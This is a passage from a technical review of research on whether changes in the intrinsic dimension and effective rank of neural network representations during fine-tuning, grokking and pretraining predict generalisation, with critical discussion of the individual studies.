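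With correct labels, the dimension fell and then settled as test accuracy reached its highest level. With wrong labels, it fell less and then rose, while test accuracy rose and then fell. Ma and colleagues suggest that mislabelled examples cause the rise in dimension. If a photograph of a cat is labelled as a dog, training gradually moves its vector towards those of the dog pictures, but the photograph still has a cat's features, so its vector remains an outlier. The group of dog vectors then extends in an extra direction to include it, which raises the local dimension. The team used the rise as a signal to change the loss function, so that the network would stop fitting the wrong labels.

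More recent work supports part of this. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) counted the directions that contribute to the variation among each image's ten nearest neighbours. Late in training, this number was higher in networks whose training data had more wrong labels, with a correlation of about 0.95. That result comes from one type of network and one set of photographs. Their main measure, which tracks loops in the cloud instead of dimension, behaved differently on a second set of photographs.

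Instruction data contains some errors, but far fewer than 40% of its answers are random. Ma and colleagues expected that training for too long on correct labels would eventually raise the dimension too, but in their runs with correct labels it only fell. Their experiments therefore link the rise to fitting wrong labels, not to overfitting in general.

### Fine-tuning narrows the text it uses

Ruppik and colleagues first examined how fine-tuning changes a model's representations of different kinds of text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words, for five epochs on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. They measured the local intrinsic dimension of the final layer before and after fine-tuning, using held-out MultiWOZ text, Wikipedia articles and Reddit comments about the carmaker Tesla.

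On MultiWOZ, the fine-tuned model had a much lower dimension than the base model. The standardised difference, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of values across tokens, was 1.19. If the values followed two bell curves of equal width, a random token from the fine-tuned model would have a lower dimension than one from the base model about 80% of the time. The standardised difference was only 0.08 on Reddit and 0.10 on Wikipedia, which would make that probability close to 50%. When the team fine-tuned on Reddit comments instead, the dimension fell on Reddit and hardly changed on MultiWOZ or on a second set of dialogues.

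The drop in dimension on MultiWOZ was about the same for training and held-out text, so it reflects more than memorisation of particular sentences. It also appeared in every layer. Ruppik and colleagues conclude that a lower dimension corresponds to a better fit to the new data, and that fine-tuning leaves the representation of unrelated text largely unchanged.

RoBERTa can see the words on both sides of a gap, while today's assistants see only the words before it. The team's appendix also covers a left-to-right model, OpenAI's GPT-2-medium. Fine-tuning it on MultiWOZ gave the same pattern as before. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia lowered the dimension on Wikipedia but raised it on MultiWOZ and Reddit. The team show this only in plots and do not explain it. The result counts against the idea that fine-tuning leaves the dimension on unrelated text unchanged. It also resembles the steady rise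 that Li and colleagues found on web text during Tülu's SFT, although neither team makes the comparison.

In these experiments, RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden tokens and GPT-2 learned to continue text. Both were continuing their original pretraining task on a new dataset, which isn't SFT in the strict sense. The experiments on dialogue tracking and emotion recognition, described below, are closer to SFT because the models learned to give labelled answers.

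### What grokking adds

The clearest falls in dimension come from small networks that "grok", which means they memorise their training examples early but learn to handle new ones only much later, often suddenly. Researchers can therefore see whether dimension changes with memorisation or with generalisation, because the two happen thousands of steps apart.

Ruppik and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 197. They trained on between 10% and 50% of all possible sums and tested on the rest. Training accuracy was soon almost perfect in every run. The dimension, measured on the training sums, rose over the first few thousand steps. In the runs that went on to generalise, it then dropped sharply at about the time accuracy on unseen sums began to climb. With only 10% or 15% of the sums, the network did not generalise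 within 60,000 steps, and its dimension rose and stayed high.

This result is attractive because the team could tell successful runs from unsuccessful ones using only the training data. The runs had the same training accuracy but differed in dimension. The paper describes the drop in dimension as predicting grokking, which is a little strong, since the drop coincides with the improvement on unseen sums and a held-out set would have revealed that improvement at about the same time.

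Other groups have found the same drop. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, had already reported it for division instead of addition. They measured the dimension in the last layer on held-out problems. The lowest dimension reached during training averaged 8.53 among networks that grokked and 16.16 among those that did not. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, broadly followed the Ruppik set-up but used test data and three different divisors. The dimension rose to between 20 and 25 during memorisation and fell to about 5 when the network generalised.

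Studies that measure rank have found a similar pattern. *Deep Grokking* (2024) linked grokking in deeper networks to the rank of their internal features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the effective rank of the weights reached its minimum as networks generalised. This happened even without weight decay, a penalty on large weights that itself lowers rank.

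It is much less clear that the narrowing causes the generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, tested this for the rank of a network's weights. They saved small transformers every 250 training steps and recorded when test accuracy first reached 95%, which ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The effective rank of one important weight matrix fell fastest about 900 steps after the network reached that accuracy, whether it got there early or late. The rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15 to 23% in networks that only memorised.

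Mehendale and Chopra then forced the rank to be low from the start, which should have made the networks generalise sooner if low rank produced generalisation. Capping that matrix at a rank of 32, 24 or 16 never made the average network grok sooner, although the finished solution needed only about 13 directions. Capping the rank of the embedding, the table of vectors for the input tokens, prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. They compared each capped network with an uncapped one built in the same way, because the method of imposing the cap also changes how quickly a network learns. They conclude that the compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

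Their conclusion applies to weights, and nobody has run an equally direct test on the dimension of representations. Tang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. In their transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the matching changes in the loop structure of the representations, while in a simpler type of network the two changed together.

Grokking is also very different from ordinary fine-tuning. These networks start from random weights and train for tens of thousands of steps. Their problem has an exact rule and therefore a compact solution, but an instruction dataset may not have one. When Tang and colleagues used handwritten digits instead, the sharp change in loop structure disappeared.

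### Levelling off and rising again

In their other two training studies, Ruppik and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on labelled data. The first task was dialogue state tracking, in which a model keeps a record of what a user has asked for. After "I need a cheap hotel in the north", the record should contain a price range and an area. They trained a RoBERTa-based tracker on MultiWOZ for 20 epochs and repeated the run with six random seeds. The main score was joint goal accuracy, the share of turns for which the whole record is correct.

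The loss on held-out dialogues reached its minimum after about 7,500 batches and then got worse, but joint goal accuracy on the same dialogues kept improving until about 25,000 batches. The dimension fell while accuracy was improving and levelled off when it stopped. A developer who relied on the held-out loss would have stopped training far too early, and the dimension would have been a better guide to when to stop. In longer runs of 50 epochs, the dimension also levelled off after about 20 epochs, with no reported rise.

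The second task was to sort users' messages into seven emotions with a classifier built on BERT. The average dimension fell from about 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose slowly to about 8 over the rest of training. Held-out loss rose strongly after the first epoch, which Ruppik and colleagues take to confirm that the model was overfitting.

However, they interpret held-out loss differently in the two studies. In dialogue tracking they call a rising loss misleading, while in emotion recognition they treat it as good evidence of overfitting. Either interpretation could be right, because loss can rise while answers improve. If a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer and lowers the probability of the right one from 0.2 to 0.01, the loss on that example rises from 1.61 to 4.61, even though the model's answer was already wrong.

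The two classification scores for emotion recognition, which both leave out neutral messages (the largest group), are therefore a better guide. The score that gives more weight to common emotions declined from the end of the second epoch, while the score that counts every emotion equally improved until about the third. The model was getting better at rare emotions and worse at common ones. Stopping training when the dimension was lowest would have avoided the decline but missed the improvement. The rise in dimension did accompany a change in what the model was learning, but only part of that change was overfitting.

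The dimension fell by about 2.7 and then rose by only about 0.75, so even the overfitted model's dimension was well below its starting value. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have reported that fine-tuning narrows representations and missed the later rise.

### Llama models over fifteen epochs

Janapati and Ji looked for similar changes in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B. They used LoRA to fine-tune each model separately on eight datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Each training set had 1,000 examples. They trained the models for 15 epochs of about 62 weight updates each, and measured accuracy and intrinsic dimension after every epoch. They averaged the dimension across layers to get a single number for the whole model.

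The dimension sometimes fell in the early epochs and generally rose later. It changed most in the later layers, even though LoRA applied the same kind of correction to every layer. The dimension usually changed in the same way for training and validation examples, as Ruppik and colleagues had also found, so the rise was not confined to the training text. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU exam questions, the dimension increased throughout fine-tuning. Meanwhile, training accuracy kept improving but validation accuracy levelled off, which fits the idea that the later rise helps mainly with the training examples.

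Janapati and Ji also ran a comparison on four models, adding Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They stopped these runs after four epochs because they had noticed that models tended to overfit after that. At four epochs the average dimension was close to that of the untuned model, but accuracy had changed a great deal. Averaged over the four models, it rose from 0.374 to 0.676 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.685 to 0.944 on film reviews. The smallest gain was on a test of grammatical judgement, from 0.720 to 0.750.

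### Is it one curve?

Some of these results fit a single curve in which dimension falls while a model learns and rises when it overfits, although neither team proposes this for both sets of experiments. The emotion classifier's dimension began to rise after one epoch, and the Llama models' dimension generally rose in the later epochs, when Janapati and Ji saw overfitting. They also found that large jumps in validation accuracy sometimes coincided with drops in dimension, as on a set of common-sense questions.

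Repetition might explain the turning point. One epoch of the emotion data contains about 66,000 messages, more than four times as many examples as a Llama model saw in all 15 epochs. If the turning point depended on the amount of training, the Llama models should have turned much later, or not at all. In both experiments, the models went over the same examples repeatedly. Repetition cannot be enough on its own, though, because the dialogue tracker went through its data 20 times and its dimension levelled off without rising.

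The single curve also has problems. The early fall in the Llama models was only occasional, and on MMLU there was almost no fall. If narrowing were a general sign of learning, the dimension should have been clearly lower after four epochs, when the models had learned a lot and had not yet begun to overfit badly. Instead it was close to its starting value. An early fall and a later rise could have cancelled out, or the average across layers could have hidden opposite changes in different layers, but neither explanation has been established.

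Some evidence is against this view. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, report that intrinsic dimension tends to increase as instruction tuning progresses and that it correlates with how well the model generalises, which would make the rise a good sign. They also found that, within one model, correct answers have a lower dimension than incorrect ones, so whether a low dimension is a good sign can depend on whether one is comparing answers or checkpoints.

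Janapati and Ji tested whether a higher dimension could be used to pick the best checkpoint, as that work suggested, and found that in general it could not. They did not find that a lower dimension could be used either. They suggest that dimension may not be directly related to accuracy, partly because prompting a model with worked examples gave higher dimensions than fine-tuning but lower accuracy. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) compared different Llama models and found that the better ones tended to have a lower dimension in the last layer, but it calls this only a weak proxy for generalisation.

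A low dimension can also accompany poor performance. When Brown and colleagues trained image classifiers with increasing amounts of regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely), the dimension of the last layer kept falling, while accuracy on held-out images rose and then dropped. The networks still classified their training images almost perfectly, so the drop could not be detected from training accuracy or last-layer dimension. The dimension of the early layers had also fallen, and Brown and colleagues suspect that those layers were no longer extracting enough detail. The best networks had a high dimension in the early layers and a low one at the end.

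Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. For example, such a layer cannot spread a line out to fill a sheet. But when they applied TwoNN and a closely related estimator to Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, the estimates increased, especially across the early layers, so they cannot be tracking the true dimension. Janapati and Ji found a correlation of 0.7 between TwoNN and another estimator, but this does little to validate TwoNN, because both methods estimate the same quantity from distances between neighbours.

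Brown and colleagues had noticed the same inconsistency but kept using TwoNN, arguing that changes in the distances between neighbours are still informative about how complex a representation is. That seems a reasonable defence of the training studies, which compare checkpoints. Under this reading, though, a fall from 9.94 to 7.25 shows that the local arrangement of the points has changed, not that the model has stopped using two or three of its coordinates.

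### Overfitting is not the same as failing on unfamiliar data

All these training studies test only in-distribution performance. Even in grokking, the "unseen" sums are randomly selected from the same table as the training sums. Overfitting is also about in-distribution performance, since a model overfits when it does well on its training examples at the expense of new ones like them. Li and colleagues' claim, however, is about out-of-distribution data.

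A model can easily do well on held-out data that resembles its training data and still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an emotion classifier learns that "thanks" means a satisfied customer. This may work well on held-out booking conversations, so the classifier has not overfitted in the usual sense. It could still fail on Reddit, where "thanks" is often sarcastic. Learning a simple rule that covers many messages might also lower the dimension, because those messages would end up with similar representations. The dimension would then fall while results improved on familiar data and worsened elsewhere.

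The RoBERTa experiment comes closest to filling this gap, since Ruppik and colleagues measured the dimension on Reddit and Wikipedia, but they report no loss or accuracy for those texts. The model's performance on them could have changed even though its average dimension did not. For instance, fine-tuning could rotate the whole cloud, which would preserve every distance between neighbours but change the output layer's predictions. The GPT-2 experiment also lacks a performance measure, so although fine-tuning on Wikipedia raised the dimension on dialogues and Reddit comments, we cannot tell whether the model became worse at predicting them.

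## The view that losing dimensions is what harms generalisation

Researchers who work on image classifiers have tested them directly on unfamiliar data, and many expect the opposite of what Li and colleagues propose. They think that a network with varied representations keeps features a new task might need, and that when training removes dimensions, it harms generalisation by removing some of those features. The evidence for this is fairly strong for image classifiers but much weaker for language models.

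### The tunnel effect

A network trained to sort photographs into ten classes gains nothing from preserving the differences between photographs of the same class. Late in training, the vectors it produces for photographs in each class often bunch tightly around their average, and the ten averages move as far apart as possible, which leaves them equally spaced. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse. Ten equally spaced points need only nine dimensions, however many the vectors have, so the network can sort the photographs very well while discarding the information that would distinguish two breeds within a single "dog" class.

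Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, looked at where in a network this compression happens. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and fitted a linear probe at every layer. In the 19-layer VGG-19, the probe at layer 7 came within 2% of the final accuracy. The later layers added almost nothing to accuracy but cut the rank of the representations to about ten. They call these later layers the "tunnel" and the earlier ones the "extractor".

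They then fitted new probes to photographs from ten classes that the network had never seen. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and fell after it, closely following the rank. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there, so the compression was not a result of training for too long.

This "rank" counts the directions whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest, unlike the effective rank that Li and colleagues use. The count is very sensitive to small directions near that threshold. For example, if a cloud of points has one direction of variance 1 and 99 directions of variance 0.002, and those 99 variances shrink to 0.0005, the count falls from 100 to 1, while the effective rank only falls from about 3.3 to 1.5.

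In an experiment closer to fine-tuning, Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Its accuracy on the first five was then only 51%. Fitting a new classifier to the tunnel's output raised this to 56%, while fitting one to the extractor's output raised it to 74%. Much of the information about the first task had therefore survived the second round of training, but the tunnel made it harder to recover.

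### When the effect weakens or disappears

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the tunnel effect depends on conditions such as CIFAR's small images, which are 32 pixels wide, or having only ten classes. They trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 classes from ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes. Their main measure was the accuracy of a probe near the end of the network as a percentage of the accuracy at the best layer, so a network that scores 100% has no tunnel.

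By this measure, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel, retaining less than 80% of their best accuracy on unfamiliar data, and four had practically none. Several choices made a large difference:

| Comparison | Accuracy retained in the first case | Accuracy retained in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, or random crops and flips | 64% | 78% |
| CIFAR with 10 classes, or with 100 | 36% | 73% |
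| Early layers that shrink the image, or that keep its full size | 65% | 84% |
| VGG-style network with 11 layers, or with 17 | 89% | 69% |
| 11-layer VGG-style network, or ResNet-34 with more parameters per training image | 87% | 63% |

The number of classes mattered far more than the number of images. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, going from 10 classes to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding more images of the same 100 classes did little. The comparison in the last row is harder to interpret because ResNet-34 is also deeper and has a different design, so its extra parameters may not have caused the drop.

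Higher resolution usually helped, but not always. Without random crops and flips, the 17-layer network retained 46% of its best accuracy at 32 pixels and 64% at 224 pixels, while a small vision transformer fell from 95% to 64%. The transformer's accuracy on unfamiliar data was about 32% at both resolutions, so the low-resolution version was no better. It retained a larger share because its middle layers had learned less, which means a network can score well on this measure with mediocre accuracy at every layer.

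Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet's full 1,000 classes. Only two, both versions of ResNet-50, had a tunnel, and it was weak. The team therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the tunnel gets shorter as the training data becomes more diverse, and can vanish. They also repeated the two-task experiment with larger sets of classes and got the opposite result. Keeping the tunnel led to better recovery of the first task than removing it, at 57% against 52% for the larger images.

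Their main comparisons track probe accuracy, not rank, so the results show when late layers lose useful information but not whether a fall in rank accounts for it. They also did not test language models. If diversity is what matters, a model pretrained on a wide range of text should have little or no tunnel, and fine-tuning it to label film reviews as positive or negative should be riskier than fine-tuning it on varied instructions. This extrapolates from experiments on photographs, but if it holds, the choice of SFT data would be central.

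### Changing the rank on purpose

The layers of a network differ in many ways besides rank, so a stronger test is to train the same network with more or less compression. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, did this by changing the softmax temperature, a number that divides the class scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. If two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.55 at temperature 10.

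At a high temperature, a network therefore has to produce much larger scores to make a confident prediction. The quickest way is to amplify the same direction in every layer, because the effects multiply: doubling a direction in each of eight layers makes it 256 times as large. A few directions come to dominate, and the rank falls. The low rank makes the collapse hard to reverse, because the rank of a layer's weight gradient cannot exceed the rank of the representations coming into that layer.

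The network can still classify well because the softmax does not need many dimensions. Masarczyk and colleagues prove that class scores of rank 2 are enough to give probabilities of full rank, whatever the number of classes. For example, if the classes are placed around a circle, each can have the highest score in its own direction, and making all the scores larger increases the differences between neighbours.

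When the team trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with smaller initial scores, which has the same effect as a higher temperature, the rank of the final scores fell from 99 to 27. The final layer's shortfall relative to the best layer on unfamiliar data grew from 5% to 50%. With 1,000 classes, the rank fell from 947 to 128 and the shortfall grew from 5% to 22%.

The rank of the scores and the shortfall did not always change together. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the shortfall grew from 29% to 54% while the rank stayed at 9. A rank of 9 is expected for ten well-separated classes, so it might not have reflected compression in earlier layers. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, the rank fell from 73 to 45, but the shortfall shrank slightly, from 58% to 53%. Temperature clearly affects transfer to unfamiliar data, but the rank of the scores does not fully explain how.

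Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, pushed in the other direction. They added a term to the training loss that penalises each image's vector for being close to its nearest neighbour in the batch. This stops the vectors of a class from bunching together. They trained VGG networks on ten ImageNet classes with different penalties and fitted probes on eight unfamiliar datasets:

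| Strength of penalty | Effective rank | Error on the ten trained classes | Average probe error on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,212 | 9.2% | 77.8% |
| 0.1 | 2,964 | 9.8% | 68.9% |
| 0.2 | 3,171 | 10.2% | 67.9% |
| 0.6 | 3,761 | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| 1.0 | 4,815 | 12.8% | 65.0% |

As the effective rank rises, the network gets worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern that Li and colleagues describe for SFT. But most of the improvement on unfamiliar data comes from the weakest penalty, and the final 28% increase in rank brings almost none.

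The order of the ranks is more trustworthy than their size. This network's pooled output has only 512 dimensions, so ranks in the thousands must come from a larger set of features. The same paper also says that the rank without a penalty ended near 10 in a similar experiment. Because the penalty acts on distances between neighbours, it preserves variety within each class as well as raising the rank, and either effect could explain why it helps the probes.

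Collapse also has the advantage of making unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise as unfamiliar. In a VGG network trained on 100 classes, Harun and colleagues compared a layer with little collapse and a later one with a lot. Probes on unfamiliar data had an error of 42% at the earlier layer and 66% at the later one. But a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 88% of unfamiliar ones at the earlier layer, compared with 65% at the later one. A developer who wants a model to detect that a request is outside its training might therefore prefer more collapse than one who wants the model to answer it.

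### Instruction tuning on many tasks

For language models, the most direct support comes from Yin and colleagues. They tuned Llama-2-7B for 3,000 steps on 756 tasks from SUPER-NI, a collection of varied tasks with instructions, using 200 examples per task. Every 300 steps, they measured accuracy and local intrinsic dimension on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from TydiQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer.

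Accuracy and dimension both rose overall on TriviaQA and TydiQA. They also dipped together, at steps 600 and 1,800 on TriviaQA and at step 1,800 on TydiQA. Yin and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks makes the representations richer, and that developers might use dimension to choose a checkpoint.

The shared dips are more interesting than the shared rise, and a change in the mix of right and wrong answers should not have produced them. The team had found that wrong answers have a higher dimension, so a drop in accuracy should have raised the average dimension.

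Even so, a few matching dips among ten checkpoints are weak evidence, and the paper does not report a correlation. The dip at step 1,800 appeared on both datasets, so a bad stretch of training could have disturbed both the geometry and the answers without either affecting the other. Janapati and Ji looked for the same link in their own fine-tuning runs and did not find it in general.

The measurement is also less local than its name suggests. Where TwoNN uses two neighbours, this estimator uses T of them:

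dimension = 1 / average of ln(r_T / r_j)

Here r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, r_T is the distance to the furthest one used, and the average is over the nearer neighbours. Yin and colleagues set T to 500. With 1,000 questions in the sample, each "local" estimate covers about half the cloud, so it may reflect the cloud's overall shape as much as the number of coordinates needed near any one point.

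It is also unclear how unfamiliar the test questions were. They came from separate datasets, but a collection of 756 tasks may well include similar ones. The result fits the idea that diverse training data preserves or adds useful features, but it provides little evidence about what happens after tuning on a narrow dataset.

### Chains of fine-tuning stages

Developers often fine-tune a model several times in a row, and each stage could remove features that a later one needs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that this happens in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*. After each stage, they measured effective rank on a fixed set of texts and divided it by the number of dimensions in the vectors, so that its maximum is 1. They then gave the model a small, fixed amount of training on a later task and recorded its score.

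| Stage completed | Normalised effective rank | Score on the later task |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 0.58 | 60.7 |
| Short refresher on general instructions | 0.64 | 65.2 |

This table deserves little weight because the paper documents the experiment so poorly, although it appears to be the best evidence that narrowing harms language models. The score falls with the rank at every stage and recovers with it after the refresher. Liu and colleagues identify the model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, only in the appendix, and they do not specify the training datasets, the later task or the number of tokens used at each stage. They mention three random seeds for their core experiments but give no error bars for these figures. They also write that the score on the task being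 trained rises at every stage, but their table shows it falling from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code stage.

The ranks are surprisingly high. This model's vectors have 1,536 numbers, so a normalised value of 0.74 means an effective rank of about 1,140. The model's variance would have to be spread far more evenly than if the eigenvalues followed a power law with an exponent of 1, which would give an effective rank of only about 235.

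Even if the figures were sound, they wouldn't show whether losing dimensions was the cause. At every stage, the representations also became more aligned with one another and the predictions became more confident. The refresher could also have helped with the later task by teaching something relevant to it. Moreover, the score measures how well the model learns a new task with further training, not how well it handles an unfamiliar request without that training.

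### How opposite changes could both do harm

Li and colleagues attribute poor generalisation to dimensions that fine-tuning adds, while researchers who study collapse attribute it to dimensions that training removes. These need not be the same dimensions. Suppose a base model spreads its variance equally over four directions, all useful for some new task. Fine-tuning removes two of them and adds three that encode quirks of the training data. If the variance is again spread equally, the effective rank rises from 4 to 5, even though half the useful features are gone. If fine-tuning had added only one direction, the rank would have fallen to 3 with the same features lost. Effective rank counts useful and useless directions alike, so it can either rise or fall when performance on unfamiliar data gets worse.

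The two lines of research also test different kinds of failure. Li and colleagues examine the model's own predictions and written answers, which can get worse because the output layer has come to rely on a quirk. The image researchers replace the output layer with a new probe to test whether the features are still available.

A linear probe on a new task could therefore help to separate the two explanations. If lost dimensions are the problem, the probe should do worse after fine-tuning, and worst where training has removed the most features. Li and colleagues make no prediction about probes, but their account suggests that a probe trained on plenty of labelled examples should do about as well as before, because it can learn to ignore the added quirks. The model's own answers would still get worse. With few labelled examples, the test would be less clear, because the extra directions would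 give the probe more ways to overfit.

The probe would also need careful fitting. A feature whose variance has shrunk is still present, but a probe trained for a short time may miss it, and the fitting method can also give misleading results, as Arputharaj and colleagues found. If a well-fitted probe did worse on a model whose effective rank had risen, as Tülu's did during SFT, neither explanation would be enough by itself, because fine-tuning would have removed useful features while adding more dimensions than it removed.

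## The view that the number of dimensions says little about generalisation

Other researchers doubt that a rise or fall in the number of dimensions reveals much about generalisation. They think rank mostly reflects how developers trained a model, including details such as the batch size. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, using 108 models they trained for the purpose. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) raises similar doubts about measuring the rank of the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Both papers deal mainly with weights, so they bear only indirectly on Li and colleagues' claims about representations.

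### 108 small models

Kulkarni and colleagues trained small models in the style of AI2's OLMo on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They trained 18 models at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting the embeddings). Within each size they varied the batch size (the number of text sequences used for each weight update), the weight decay, the learning rate, how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and the number of training tokens.

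They mainly measured the unembedding matrix, which turns the final representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They computed its effective rank from its singular values, as Garrido and colleagues do, and expressed it as a percentage of the maximum possible.

Models with a higher rank tended to have a lower loss on text from the Pile, but there were large exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, rank varied from 40% to 80%. The out-of-distribution test used programming-language text. Loss on this text rose almost linearly with loss on the Pile, so in-distribution loss predicted it better than rank did. This is a fairly mild test, because the Pile contains some code.

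The team then fine-tuned the models on Python code or mathematical web pages, using ordinary next-token training rather than SFT on prompts and answers. Neither the rank of the matrix nor the pretraining loss reliably predicted how well a model learned the new data. To measure forgetting, the team tested the fine-tuned models on the Pile again. Their losses were similar whatever the original rank, and the models with the lowest weight decay, whose matrices had collapsed the most, tended to do best.

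Kulkarni and colleagues also re-examined a case in which other researchers had blamed low rank for poor performance. The smallest Pythia models get worse late in pretraining, and in Pythia-14M the rank of the unembedding matrix drops sharply at the same time. The team trained an OLMo model with a nearly identical configuration, and neither its rank nor its performance dropped in this way. They then trained another with a smaller batch size and fewer tokens. Its rank fell much lower, but its loss did not get worse. Low rank alone therefore can't explain why Pythia's performance declined.

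Rank was more informative about how models respond to quantisation, which stores a trained model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Some of the 4-million-parameter models performed well with an extremely low rank, but quantisation damaged them badly, so a low rank can indicate fragility even when the loss is low.

### Results for final-layer representations

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the last token's final-layer vector, which Li and colleagues also use. The effective rank of these representations was higher than that of the unembedding matrix and varied much less between models. The two ranks showed little relationship, and the team advise against substituting one for the other.

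The raw correlations for representations look like support for Li and colleagues. A positive value in this table means that models with a higher representation rank had a higher loss:

| Loss being predicted | Raw correlation | After removing model size and token budget | After controlling for training hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile text | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Programming-language text | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
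| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | 0.91 | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Pile text, after fine-tuning on mathematical text | 0.88 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The correlation with loss on programming-language text disappeared once the team removed a linear effect of model size and token budget. It therefore seems to come from comparing models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. A second adjustment, based on a standard formula for how loss falls as model size and data increase, left a correlation of 0.80. That is so close to the raw value that the formula may have fitted these models poorly. Controlling for the training hyperparameters reduced the correlation to 0.12, which is not statistically significant.

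The only significant figure in the last column is the −0.31 for mathematical text. It suggests that models with a higher representation rank before fine-tuning learned the new data slightly better. The results for Python code also lean that way, although the team used a different statistical model for them. If anything, this favours the researchers who worry about losing dimensions. (Kulkarni and colleagues summarise Li and colleagues as linking memorisation to a low rank, which is the wrong way round.)

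The hyperparameter control is also very strict. The team varied the models' size, data and training settings, so controlling for all of these leaves little variation in rank to correlate with anything. If a larger batch lowered the loss by raising the rank, this method would attribute the improvement to batch size and make rank look irrelevant. The team acknowledge that their results are observational.

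The relationship between rank and loss may also depend on model size. Within each size, the team calculated the correlation between the two after controlling for hyperparameters. It was close to zero for the 4- and 8-million-parameter models but −0.48 for the 75-million-parameter ones, the only significant value. With just 18 models per size and four or five control variables, this result could be due to chance. The team suggests that the correlation was weaker in the small models because it often trained them with batches that were too large. The results for the largest models in the study give the least support to the idea that rank is uninformative, and Tülu 3.1 is about a hundred times larger than these.

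### How training settings change the rank

The case that rank reflects training settings is strongest for the unembedding matrix. Larger batches consistently gave it a higher rank, but the loss improved only up to a point and then got worse. One reason may be that larger batches allow fewer updates. With 8 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, a model gets about 122,000 updates at a batch size of 32 but only about 7,600 at 512. A random matrix has a very high effective rank, so a matrix that has learned little since its random start can still have a high rank. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise compare the high-rank matrices of large-batch models with those of untrained ones.

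They suggest that with small batches, common tokens dominate the updates and keep pushing the matrix in similar directions, which lowers its rank. Stronger weight decay raised the rank at every model size but helped only the larger models. Ending training with a higher learning rate raised both the rank and the loss. Models trained on more tokens had a higher rank and a lower loss, but the team also increased the batch size, so the extra data may not be what raised the rank.

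The direction of these effects can vary between models. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) found that smaller batches also lower the rank of weight matrices in image networks. Stronger weight decay lowered it too, the opposite of its effect on OLMo's unembedding matrix. Without weight decay, batch size made almost no difference to the rank.

The argument also applies only partly to representations. In the OLMo models, batch size hardly affected the rank of the final-layer vectors. Stronger weight decay raised it, and a higher final learning rate lowered it, although a higher final learning rate had raised the rank of the unembedding matrix. Training settings can change the rank of representations, but they do not determine it as completely as they seem to determine the rank of the matrix.

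Sometimes the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, improves both rank and performance. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared two optimisers. Muon gives equal strength to all the directions in a weight matrix's gradient, while Adam rescales each entry separately. They trained language models of 124 and 354 million parameters with each optimiser and then fine-tuned them on other tasks. The Muon models had a higher effective rank across their layers and transferred better, and so did image networks trained with Muon. This is evidence against the view that rank is uninformative, but Muon could improve transfer for some other reason and raise rank as a by-product.

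### Which point belongs to which input

There is also a more basic reason to doubt that the number of dimensions predicts generalisation well. Effective rank depends on the shape of the cloud of vectors, not on which vector belongs to which input. An experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) illustrates this difference.

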